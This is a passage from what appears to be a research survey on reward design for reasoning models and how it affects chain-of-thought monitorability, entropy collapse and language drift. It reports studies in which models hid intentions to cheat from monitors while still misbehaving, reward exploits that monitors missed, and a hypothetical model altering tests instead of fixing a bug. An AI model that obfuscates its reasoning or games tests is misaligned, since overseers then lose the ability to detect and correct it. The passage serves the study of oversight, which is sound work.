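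Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores only the answer, so the reasoning trace can contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. Korbak and colleagues list several pressures that could stop the trace from revealing such things. Long training on answers alone does not reward keeping the trace readable. Scoring the trace for its length, style or content may make it reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. Pressure on the answer can also affect the trace, because largely the same weights produce both. Their examples do not include confidence, but a confidence reward averaged over every token scores the trace directly.

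Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that under strong training pressure not to state bad intentions in its trace, a model stopped stating them but kept misbehaving. Lighter pressure improved the model, but they warn that the point where improvement turns into concealment is hard to identify.

### When the trace and the output pull apart

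Pressure on the trace does not always have this effect. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) that attributes the damage to a conflict between two parts of the reward, one that depends only on the text of the trace and one that depends only on the final output. The trace reward shapes the words in the trace, while the output reward shapes the computation, because the model has to do whatever work produces a high-scoring output.

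Whether monitoring suffers depends on whether a trace can score well and also describe that work accurately:

| Relation between the rewards | Condition | Example of a trace reward | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | No high-scoring trace can describe the work the output requires | A penalty for mentioning a form of cheating that the output reward pays for | Worse |
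| Orthogonal | A trace can score well and still describe the work | A reward for writing only in capital letters | None |
| Aligned | Writing a high-scoring trace also improves the work | A reward for logically sound steps | Same or better |

In one experiment, a model had the simple task of following a series of coin flips and reporting the coin's final state, and a monitor had to recognise reasoning about the coin. A penalty on trace length conflicts with this task because the model has to track the coin in the text but loses reward for every word. Training with the penalty led to abbreviations that made it unclear what the model was reasoning about. For example, if the coin starts as heads and the instructions are to flip it, leave it, and flip it again, a full trace would record "tails, tails, heads". "T, T, H" is shorter and still fairly clear, but "0, 0, 1" could describe anything with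 two states.

Monitorability fell sharply under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the orthogonal and aligned ones. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the monitor looked for reasoning about hidden flaws in code. The conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, which may explain why some earlier experiments put pressure on the chain of thought without producing hidden reasoning.

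The scheme assumes that the trace starts out transparent and that the important reasoning happens there. It also explains little about cases in which the trace is not rewarded. Yan and Hewitt found that when a flawed reward scored the output alone, a monitor flagged only 18% of the cases in which models exploited the flaw. Leaving the trace unscored is therefore not enough to keep it informative.

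### Likelihood rewards act through the answer

Rewards computed from a model's own probabilities do not fit the scheme exactly, because they depend on the model as well as the text. Their place in the scheme is inferred from their formulas rather than shown by experiment.

A likelihood reward behaves much like an output reward. It depends only on how probable the trace makes the reference answer, and an accurate account of how to reach that answer is one way to raise it. The formula has no term that rewards particular words or penalises mentioning anything, so it adds no separate pressure on the trace that could conflict with the task.

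In one respect, a likelihood reward checks the trace more closely than an ordinary answer check. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) considers a task in which a model draws a box around an object in a picture. A reward for the box's position gives two responses the same score if they draw the same box, even if one trace identifies the right object and the other describes something unrelated. A likelihood reward can score them differently, because the correct box may be more likely after one trace than after the other. A trace that supports the answer is also more useful to a monitor than one that contradicts it.

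*OPERA* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model cannot simply babble in its trace when the reward depends on how well the trace predicts the reference answer. This is true if the whole trace is babble. But the reward does not penalise babble that leaves the answer's probability unchanged, so a useful trace could still contain a lot of it.

The placement also depends on the reference answers. If they reward something the developer does not want, a likelihood reward has the same problem as the flawed rewards Yan and Hewitt tested. The model can learn to produce the unwanted answer, and nothing requires the trace to include the reason.

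Some methods add terms that do score the trace. Yang and colleagues describe NOVER, which ranks traces by how well they predict the reference answer and gives shorter ones a bonus only if they also improve the prediction. That condition should reduce the conflict seen in the coin task, since a model cannot earn the bonus by cutting steps it needs. P2S has a model write candidate solutions while it can see the answer, and keeps the one that best predicts that answer. It then rewards each part of a new trace for making a later part of that solution more probable. The trace therefore has to lead towards a particular line of reasoning as well as a particular answer, which could conflict with the task if the model actually solves the problem another way.

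Confidence rewards that score only the final answer also influence the trace through that answer, but they don't check the answer against an outside reference. According to *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, the likelihood a model assigns to its own answer after its trace mostly reflects whether the answer is consistent with the trace, not whether it is correct. Consistency helps a monitor because a reader can predict the answer from the trace. But a trace that argues clearly for a wrong answer would get just as high a reward.

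### Confidence rewards act on the trace

A confidence reward averaged over every token is a trace reward, since most of the tokens it scores are usually in the trace. But unlike a penalty on length or on certain words, it can give the same text a different score later in training, because the model's predictions have changed.

A model can therefore increase its reward either by writing different text or by becoming more certain about text it already writes. Only the first can remove information that a monitor uses.

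Suppose that after a line of algebra, a model writes "so" 60% of the time and "wait" 40% of the time, and that 40% of the lines contain an error. The entropy at that position is 0.67 nats, and it could fall to 0.20 in at least two ways. The model could learn to recognise the errors, writing "wait" with probability 0.95 after a faulty line and "so" with probability 0.95 after a sound one, which would make "wait" a better sign of an error. Or it could learn to write "so" with probability 0.95 after every line, in which case the trace would rarely express doubt.

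The reward at that position is the same in both cases, but the second habit is easier to learn because it does not require the model to recognise an error. It probably also earns more reward on the text that follows. The next step after "so" is often routine, while after "wait" the model might recheck any of several earlier steps, so its predictions are likely to be less concentrated.

Under the scheme, a confidence reward is roughly orthogonal to the task when good reasoning consists of familiar steps in a familiar order. It may conflict with the task when good reasoning has to express doubt, retract an earlier step or use an unlikely word. It may be aligned with the task where hesitant traces tend to be wrong, as the early accuracy gains from Intuitor and similar methods suggest. The same reward could therefore help monitoring on easy problems and harm it on hard ones, where Korbak and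 colleagues expect traces to matter most.

### Whether expressions of doubt do any work

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, found that words such as "wait" can help a model, so losing them could hurt its performance. They took failed attempts at mathematics problems by two Qwen3 base models, cut each one off between 20% and 90% of the way through, and let the model continue. In some runs, they first added a short expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?", with no hint about where the error was.

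These additions led to correct answers in around 15% of the failed attempts. Without them, restarting from the 90% point almost never succeeded. Kim and colleagues explain that a model's later tokens depend on the text so far, so writing doubt down lets the model act on it. This is the kind of working memory Korbak and colleagues describe, and a reward that removed it would conflict with the task. But the experiment used only failed attempts, so it does not show how often the same words would disrupt a correct solution.

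Kim and colleagues found that when reasoning models corrected themselves without a visible error to prompt them, the solution was actually wrong only about 24% of the time on average. A confidence reward that removed most expressions of doubt would therefore remove many unnecessary ones, and accuracy might not suffer at first. But a monitor would lose a sign, though an unreliable one, of where the model was unsure. The habit is also easy to change, since about 800 training examples were enough to instil or suppress it.

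Rewards other than confidence rewards can also suppress doubt. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) counted phrases such as "let me reconsider" in solutions to the 2025 AIME. Training with ordinary GRPO made them much rarer, while a reward designed to improve calibration largely preserved them. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that lower entropy was associated with higher monitorability on most of the tasks it tested, so a more concentrated policy does not always mean worse monitoring.

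### The argument that probable text stays ordinary

One reason to expect confidence rewards to keep traces readable is that a language model learns its probabilities from human text, so it assigns high probability mostly to ordinary language. Invented abbreviations and strange mixtures of words should score badly, at least at the start of training.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) tried a version of this idea well before current reasoning models. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, they linked two small translation models. The first translated French into English, and the second translated that English into German. They rewarded the first model with the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence. This is very close to a likelihood reward, with the English message in place of the trace.

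The German score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a human translation, rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. One trained model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 examples, and the second model still produced the right German word. The models had developed a private vocabulary, although the reward included no term for doing so.

Lee and colleagues then added a reward for English that a separate, frozen language model found probable. The English score recovered to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on that model's training text, and the German improved further. But the extra reward protected the form of the language better than its meaning. They imagine the models using the sentence "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion, which is perfect English but would mislead any reader. The models' real messages also overused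 common words, and they stayed closest to the intended meaning when a further reward tied them to a picture.

These networks were tiny compared with current models and had learned far less language, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The distinction between form and meaning still applies, because a reward for probable text can keep a trace fluent without making it describe the model's reasoning accurately.

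Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, use a similar reward with recent reasoning models. The reward is 1 point for a correct answer plus a small coefficient times the trace's total log-probability under a frozen base model, so each unlikely token lowers it. With mild pressure, the average accuracy of one 1.5-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.8% to 46.3%, and its traces became 24% shorter. Massoli and colleagues report that the traces remained fluent and that training removed chatty filler and repeated checking. A reader would probably find such traces easier to follow, but the researchers did not test whether a monitor could learn as much from them.

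Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) argue in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* that, with likelihood rewards, a KL penalty towards the original model makes private codes unlikely, because text that is improbable under the original model lowers the training objective. They trained Llama to write traces from which it could predict the answer without seeing the question again. During training, the traces also became more useful to Mistral, Phi and the much older GPT-2, which is very unlikely to have been able to decode a sophisticated code.

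This is good evidence against a private language in that experiment, but weaker evidence that the trace reflects the model's reasoning, since a trace that only stated the answer would also help GPT-2. Viteri and colleagues do not claim that their traces are fully faithful, and they acknowledge that the model could in principle work out the answer while reading the question and write the justification afterwards.

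### The argument that a model can learn its own shorthand

The frozen scorers in these experiments give ordinary language the same advantage throughout training. When the current policy scores itself, as in Intuitor, an abbreviation it starts to use regularly becomes probable and no longer lowers the score.

The formulas allow this to go to an extreme. A policy that wrote the same string of nonsense every time, with complete certainty, would earn the highest possible entropy or mean log-probability reward, since neither formula refers to human language. In the objective derived earlier for a self-scored policy, the only term that involves the reference model comes from the KL penalty. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) splits that penalty in two:

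KL(p ‖ q) = −Σ p log q − H(p)

The policy can lower the penalty by writing text that is probable under the reference model q and by keeping its own entropy H(p) high. A confidence reward pushes that entropy down and does nothing to make the text more probable under q. Viteri and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.1, twenty times the one in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of confidence rewards. The two setups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the penalty may have done much less to keep the text close to ordinary language in the confidence runs.

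The blog post *Tuning chain of thought on questions with verifiable answers* argues that a model trained only to reach correct answers only has to convince itself, so it will fit its reasoning to what it alone understands and neglect arguments that would persuade others. The post is about rewards for correct answers, but the argument applies at least as well when the model also computes the reward. Zhao and colleagues start from a similar premise when they claim that Intuitor makes traces more interpretable, but their claim holds only as long as the model and its readers find the same text easy to follow.

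Answer-based training provides some evidence that reasoning can be useful to a model without being legible to a reader. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that the reasoning models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and stray foreign characters in their traces before giving perfectly coherent answers. Claude models did this much less. Removing the illegible parts considerably lowered performance, so those parts seem to have been useful.

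Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that rewarding only correct answers does not limit how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas fine-tuning on written solutions does. They measure drift as the KL divergence from the distribution of human language to the model's own. This measure is broad, because even a model that always wrote the same clear solution would count as having drifted far, since it lacks the variety of human writing. The proof shows that unreadable traces are possible when only correct answers are rewarded, but it does not show that they are likely.

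Their experiments test readability more directly. They trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, by reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning on written solutions. They then showed other models part of each trace, without the question, and asked them to predict the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning. Copies of the same model trained with a different random seed had the same difficulty, which suggests that each training run produced its own patterns of reasoning. A monitor trained in the same way as the model it watches might therefore be no better than other monitors at following that model's reasoning.

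Qwen's traces showed almost no drift. About two-thirds of its accuracy gain came from learning to stop after giving an answer it could already produce, so it had little need for new ways of reasoning. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when a model has to discover new behaviour and stays small when training only sharpens existing behaviour.

If that is right, a confidence reward should cause less drift than a reward for correct answers on difficult new tasks, because it mostly sharpens the model's existing distribution. The failures that He and colleagues saw under confidence rewards also look more like collapse than like a new shorthand. A private shorthand would have trouble getting started, because unusual text is rare in the model's samples and low in confidence early in training. But self-certainty can also favour a rare choice if confident predictions follow it, as in Lu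 and colleagues' two-token example. An abbreviation that made the rest of a trace easy to predict could spread in the same way.

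## Whether confidence rewards narrow how a model reasons

Researchers use the word "collapse" for at least four changes in a trained model. Its token entropy may fall, meaning that its next-token predictions become more concentrated. Its text may become repetitive. It may use fewer distinct methods to solve a problem. Its pass@k may fall, meaning that it solves fewer problems when given k attempts at each.

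A model's token entropy, the number of methods it uses and its pass@k can each change without the others. Suppose a model chooses between two methods with equal probability at the first token of a 500-token solution, and is then certain of every later token. Its average entropy is only 0.0014 nats per token, yet it uses both methods. A model that always uses one method but words it differently each time has a much higher entropy. Pass@k records only whether at least one of k attempts is correct, so *EliteReplay* (2026) adds U@k, the expected number of different strategies among the correct solutions in k attempts.

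The four changes also affect monitoring in different ways, because a monitor usually reads one trace at a time. A model that always solves a problem the same way may be no harder to follow than one that varies its approach. But repetition within a trace, or the loss of expressions of doubt, changes what the monitor reads.

### The covariance lemma

Zhang and colleagues explain why average entropy, mean log-probability and self-certainty all lower a policy's entropy. They start from a lemma about one small update:

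H(p_new) − H(p_old) ≈ −Cov(log p(v), Δz(v))

Here z(v) is the score that softmax turns into the probability of token v, and Δz(v) is how much the update changes that score. The covariance weights each token by its probability. So entropy falls when training mostly raises the scores of tokens that were already probable, and rises when it mostly raises those of improbable ones.

A distribution over three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.80 nats. Adding 0.1 to the first token's score lowers the entropy to 0.77. Adding 0.1 to the third token's score instead raises it to 0.82.

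Average entropy is the simplest of the three rewards, because its expected value is exactly the policy's negative entropy. Mean log-probability gives more reward to more probable text, so it tends to raise the scores of tokens that were already probable. The derivative of self-certainty with respect to the score of token v is p(v) − 1/V, where p(v) is the token's probability and V is the vocabulary size. Increasing self-certainty therefore raises the score of every token with probability above 1/V and lowers the rest.

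The self-certainty proof assumes that training adjusts the scores to increase self-certainty directly, so it does not cover GRPO, which treats self-certainty as a fixed number and reinforces responses with higher self-certainty. When Zhao and colleagues optimised self-certainty directly, accuracy rose and then collapsed, while the GRPO version trained stably. Even so, entropy fell steadily under all three rewards in Zhang and colleagues' own GRPO runs.

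### Starting entropy

If these rewards help by lowering entropy, a model that starts with low entropy should gain less from them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by blending a base model, trained only to predict text, with an instruct model, trained further to follow instructions, and then training the blends with self-certainty as the reward. Each weight in a blend is r times the instruct model's weight plus (1 − r) times the base model's.

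| Share of the instruct model (r) | Starting entropy | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | Clear gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Clear gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Clear gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Clear gain |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or none |
| 1 | 0.377 | Little or none |

The pattern fits the prediction, but blending also changes how well a model follows instructions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of entropy. A base model that often puts its answer in the wrong place has more room to improve with almost any training that corrects the placement.

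Training on confidence can make an instruct model less accurate. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 63.6% to 49.6% on MATH500 over 80 updates with self-certainty as the reward, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 53.2% to 67.0%. Zhang and colleagues think the Math model's extra mathematical training lets it reason well with less deliberation.

### Early gains from formatting

Zhang and colleagues also sorted Qwen2.5-3B's MATH500 responses by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format:

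| Update | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers | All wrong-format responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 | 2 |

The benchmark score rose over the first 20 updates because 28 more responses had both the right answer and the right format, but the model found no more right answers than before. By update 40, it found about a tenth fewer.

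Zhang and colleagues seem to have swapped the final totals of right and wrong answers. The paper reports 235 right answers, which would be a drop of almost a fifth, but its breakdown adds up to 261 right and 235 wrong. Its accuracy figure of 52.6% also fits 261.

Some of the formatting failures came from too much checking. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B had to find the smallest rotation that returns a regular pentagon to its original position. It wrote about 2,600 tokens, switched between 72 and 360 degrees, and reached the length limit before giving an answer. After 40 updates on average entropy, it worked out 72 degrees, checked the result briefly and stopped.

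The limit on response length may explain why results differed between two math benchmarks. With average entropy as the reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500, where the limit was 3,072 tokens. On the 2025 AIME, where the limit was 20,480, it first rose from 50.0% to 61.5% and then fell to 30.8%. Each AIME problem is worth almost four points, so those scores are noisy, but the results suggest that shorter reasoning helped mainly where long reasoning hit the token limit.

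### Words that mark doubt and changes of plan

Zhang and colleagues counted uses of 14 "transitional words", such as "but", "however", "wait", "check", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively". These words tend to have high entropy and to mark a turn in the reasoning. The table compares their frequency with accuracy on MATH500 during training on self-certainty.

| Model | Measure | Start | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
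|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Word frequency | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Word frequency | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Word frequency | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |

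They argue that losing a few of these words corrects underconfidence, while losing more leads to overconfidence, in which the model settles on an early conclusion without considering alternatives. Qwen3-1.7B fits this account well. Qwen3-4B fits it less well, because its use of the words levelled off after 20 updates while its accuracy kept falling until about update 60. Qwen2.5-3B hardly used the words to begin with, so their loss can explain only part of its decline.

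Such words can help a monitor because they often show where the model was unsure or changed its plan. Suppose a coding model gives up on fixing a bug and decides to alter the tests instead. A sentence beginning with "alternatively" would show the monitor where the plan changed. If the model went straight to altering the tests, the monitor would have to recognise the problem from the action alone.

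Zhang and colleagues did not test a monitor, though, so it is an inference that fewer of these words make monitoring worse. Their list also includes "let", "if", "suppose" and "recall", which often introduce an ordinary step, and the published totals do not separate these from the words that express doubt. Many of the lost expressions of doubt may also have been false alarms, as most were in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

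In another example, the task was to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, and confirmed it by substituting two values of x, but ran out of space while still working out how to write it. After 80 updates on average entropy, it added the terms 5x, 7x, −12x, −8x and −5x, got −5x instead of −13x, and gave the wrong answer without checking. The mistake is visible in the reasoning, but nothing in the wording would alert a reader to it.

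### Repetition

Repetition is the easiest of the four changes to see. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already repeated itself often, with average entropy as the reward. Within a few updates, the model wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt.

The larger Qwen2.5-3B avoided this early in training. Over two passes through the data, the entropy and self-certainty rewards led to similar peak accuracy. The model then stayed near its peak with self-certainty, but with entropy its accuracy declined steadily and its responses grew longer. Zhao and colleagues also tried log-probability as a reward. Using the total over the response made the 3-billion-parameter model's responses very short, while using the average per token made the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses too long. On a different model, He and colleagues saw similar failures.

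*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) warns that confidence rewards push models towards common, predictable phrases in writing tasks, and it adds a correction to the reward to counter this. Readers might not notice predictable phrasing as readily as a repeated character, because each response could look normal on its own.

### High-entropy words and exploration bonuses

A reward that lowers entropy everywhere has the strongest effect where the model has real choices to make. Zhang and colleagues took the idea of transitional words from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), which claims that a minority of high-entropy tokens drives effective reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, words that connect or direct the reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", had higher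 entropy than other words. So did sentences in which the model checked its own work.

Cheng and colleagues encouraged exploration during training with verifiable rewards by adding a bonus to each token's advantage in proportion to the entropy at that position. The bonus is at most half the size of the original advantage, so an advantage of +1 can rise to at most +1.5, and one of −1 to at most −0.5. Uncertain choices therefore gain more when the answer is right and lose less when it is wrong. Training treats the entropy as a fixed number, so the model cannot get a larger bonus simply by becoming less certain.

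The model trained with the confidence bonus wrote longer responses than the model trained without it, with more connecting words and self-checks, and was no more repetitive. But its entropy was lower, at 0.17 after 2,000 updates compared with 0.34. It had learned to write these words more confidently. Low entropy by itself therefore does not show that expressions of doubt have disappeared, which is a good reason to count those words as well as measure entropy.

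The same result supports the criticism in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) that bonuses of this kind often fail to prevent entropy collapse because they strengthen learning at the positions where entropy can change most. Other methods act on entropy more directly. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the two clipping limits push entropy in opposite directions, and that tuning them can prevent collapse and improve pass@k. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies its strongest KL penalty to low-entropy tokens that contribute most to the covariance.

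These methods all still check correctness. Yang and colleagues describe one, EVOL-RL, that works without an answer key. It combines majority voting with a reward for responses that differ in meaning from the others, so agreement alone no longer earns the highest reward.

### Verifiable rewards also lower entropy

Defenders of confidence rewards can reply that training with answer keys also makes models more certain. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families on mathematics and programming with verifiable rewards. Entropy fell to nearly zero in every run that did nothing to preserve it. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

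A simple curve described the relation between performance R and entropy H:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches b − a, and the curve predicts no further gain. Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for performance, but caution that the relation is not universal. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy was an unreliable predictor of performance on most benchmarks, and that more severe entropy collapse was associated with worse calibration.

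The covariance lemma explains why both kinds of reward lower entropy and where they differ. With a verifiable reward, the covariance is positive only if more probable responses are also more often right. Cui and colleagues found that this held throughout training, most strongly on easy questions. Reinforcing an unlikely but correct response raises entropy, so hard questions can counteract the decline. A mean log-probability reward rises with the response's probability, so it pushes entropy down just as strongly when the probable response is wrong.

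A few tokens account for much of the fall in entropy. In the first update of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Penalising changes to such tokens kept entropy more than ten times as high as in ordinary GRPO. It also raised average accuracy from 38.6% to 40.6% on the 7B model and from 45.8% to 52.2% on the 32B model, so much of the fall in entropy was unnecessary for learning.

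### The pass@k debate

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its average accuracy is 10%, but with 64 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both, so its pass@64 (the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts) is close to 100%. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, its accuracy rises to 50% and its pass@64 falls to 50%.

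Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with verifiable rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning beat their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily declined.

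Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read its traces for the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one trace contained correct reasoning.

They also tested whether lower entropy caused the narrowing. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens its distribution, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing. A KL penalty did not help either: it left accuracy about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably.

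The finding depends on the model and the task. Cheng and colleagues, using GRPO without their bonus, got opposite results on two models of the same size:

| Model and test | Base | After GRPO | GRPO with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500, pass@16 | 88.8% | 65.4% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 AIME, pass@256 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500, pass@16 | 88.6% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
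| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 2025 AIME, pass@256 | 50.7% | 57.4% | 63.6% |

The second model became able to solve more problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes that the base model sets a fixed limit. It argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base version when training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks.

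### Distinct solution methods

Recent studies that count solution methods directly mostly find that models use fewer of them after training with verifiable rewards. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built ModeBench, a set of tasks with several valid solutions and a checker that identifies which one the model found. Training with GRPO made Qwen2.5-3B more accurate, but a single solution came to dominate its output. When the researchers stored one correct example of each solution and trained on all of them equally, both accuracy and variety increased.

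*DyJR* (2026) used a more controlled test, in which a model first learned five ways to turn a question into a database query. After GRPO, the model used only one of the five across 32 responses for 95% of the questions. With a training method designed to preserve variety, it used at least two for 89% of them. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports a broader but milder effect. After GRPO, a Qwen2.5 model's correct solutions were less varied on all six mathematics benchmarks by all three measures.

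A model can lose a method by no longer starting it or by no longer finishing it successfully. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes these cases using Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, for which software can list every solution. It groups the solutions by their first number and operation and, as its title suggests, attributes the narrowing to models starting fewer methods. If that also holds for ordinary problems, a monitor would encounter fewer initial plans, but the reasoning within each plan might stay as informative as before.

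### What is special to confidence rewards

The evidence on the two kinds of reward overlaps less than the shared word "collapse" suggests:

| Change | Measured under confidence rewards | Measured under verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Lower token entropy | Zhang and colleagues; *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) | Cui and colleagues; *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* |
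| Repetitive text | Zhao and colleagues; He and colleagues; *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* | *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* |
| Fewer solution methods | – | d'Aliberti and colleagues; *DyJR*; *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*; *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* |
| Lower pass@k | – | Yue and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues |

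*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* provides the most direct comparison, because it tracks the same measures under several confidence rewards and under ordinary GRPO on programming tasks:

| Measure | Early in training | Confidence rewards, update 100 | GRPO, update 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
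| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

Here, most of the damage to the trace is specific to the confidence rewards. Responses became much shorter and reasoning words made up a smaller share of them, so the number of reasoning words per response must have fallen by well over 90%. A monitor would have had far less to read, and a larger share of it would have been repetition.

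However, the comparison covers only 100 updates, and verifiable rewards also drove entropy close to zero in Cui and colleagues' longer runs. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* found that ordinary GRPO can also remove expressions of doubt.

Confidence rewards do not always have these effects. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-3B wrote longer responses when rewarded for self-certainty than when rewarded using answer keys, and its MATH500 score ended well above where it began. Zhang and colleagues used the same model, reward and training problems, but their model had fallen below its starting score by update 60. Zhao and colleagues also found that variation in correctness among responses to the same question fell by about the same amount under both rewards. This is a poor measure of variety in methods, since eight correct responses have no variation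 in correctness whether they use one method or eight.

A fair comparison of how many methods two models use needs the same number of correct solutions from each, because a more accurate model otherwise has more chances to show variety. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares two models trained with verifiable rewards this way. It takes the 441 MATH500 problems that both models solved at least eight times in 32 attempts, draws eight correct solutions from each, removes the final answers, and uses software to group the traces by mathematical plan. The same procedure could compare a model trained on self-certainty with one trained on answer keys, and show whether confidence rewards leave a model with fewer methods or mainly change how it writes them down.

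## Whether likelihood rewards shorten or empty the written reasoning

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, confidence rewards made responses much shorter. A likelihood reward might shorten them less, because it scores a reasoning trace by how probable the trace makes a known answer. Training should therefore preserve reasoning that makes the right answer more probable, but the reward favours a shorter trace or none at all when the reasoning makes no difference or makes the answer less probable.

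*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, a study by a team based mainly at Meta, found that likelihood rewards shortened the reasoning traces when the reference answers were short and almost eliminated them when the answers were long.

### Two models and four datasets

The Meta researchers trained two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Two of their datasets, MATH (about 7,000 problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), contain math problems with short answers that software can check. Alpaca has about 50,000 general instructions, mostly with long written responses. NuminaProof, which the researchers filtered from a larger math collection, has about 50,000 theorems with full proofs.

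On each dataset, the experiments compared rewards based on the reference answer's probability (as in VeriFree), its log-probability, and the average probability of its tokens (much as in *RLPR*). They also included the multi-sample form of JEPO. The baseline was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to answer the question without writing any reasoning first. On the short-answer datasets, the experiments also included ordinary reinforcement learning with an exact-match check.

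Like the one-sample form of JEPO, the log-probability method trains the model directly on the reference answer. The model can therefore improve its score by writing better traces or by getting better at predicting that answer.

### Short answers

The table shows results on MATH with 32 traces per question, for answers from greedy decoding and from random sampling. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the reference answer, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 2 means the model typically gives each correct token a probability of about one half. Trace lengths are in tokens and include formatting, so rows without a trace still show 5 tokens.

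| Model and training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.29 | 327 |
| Llama, exact-match check | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.87 | 321 |
| Llama, probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.14 | 314 |
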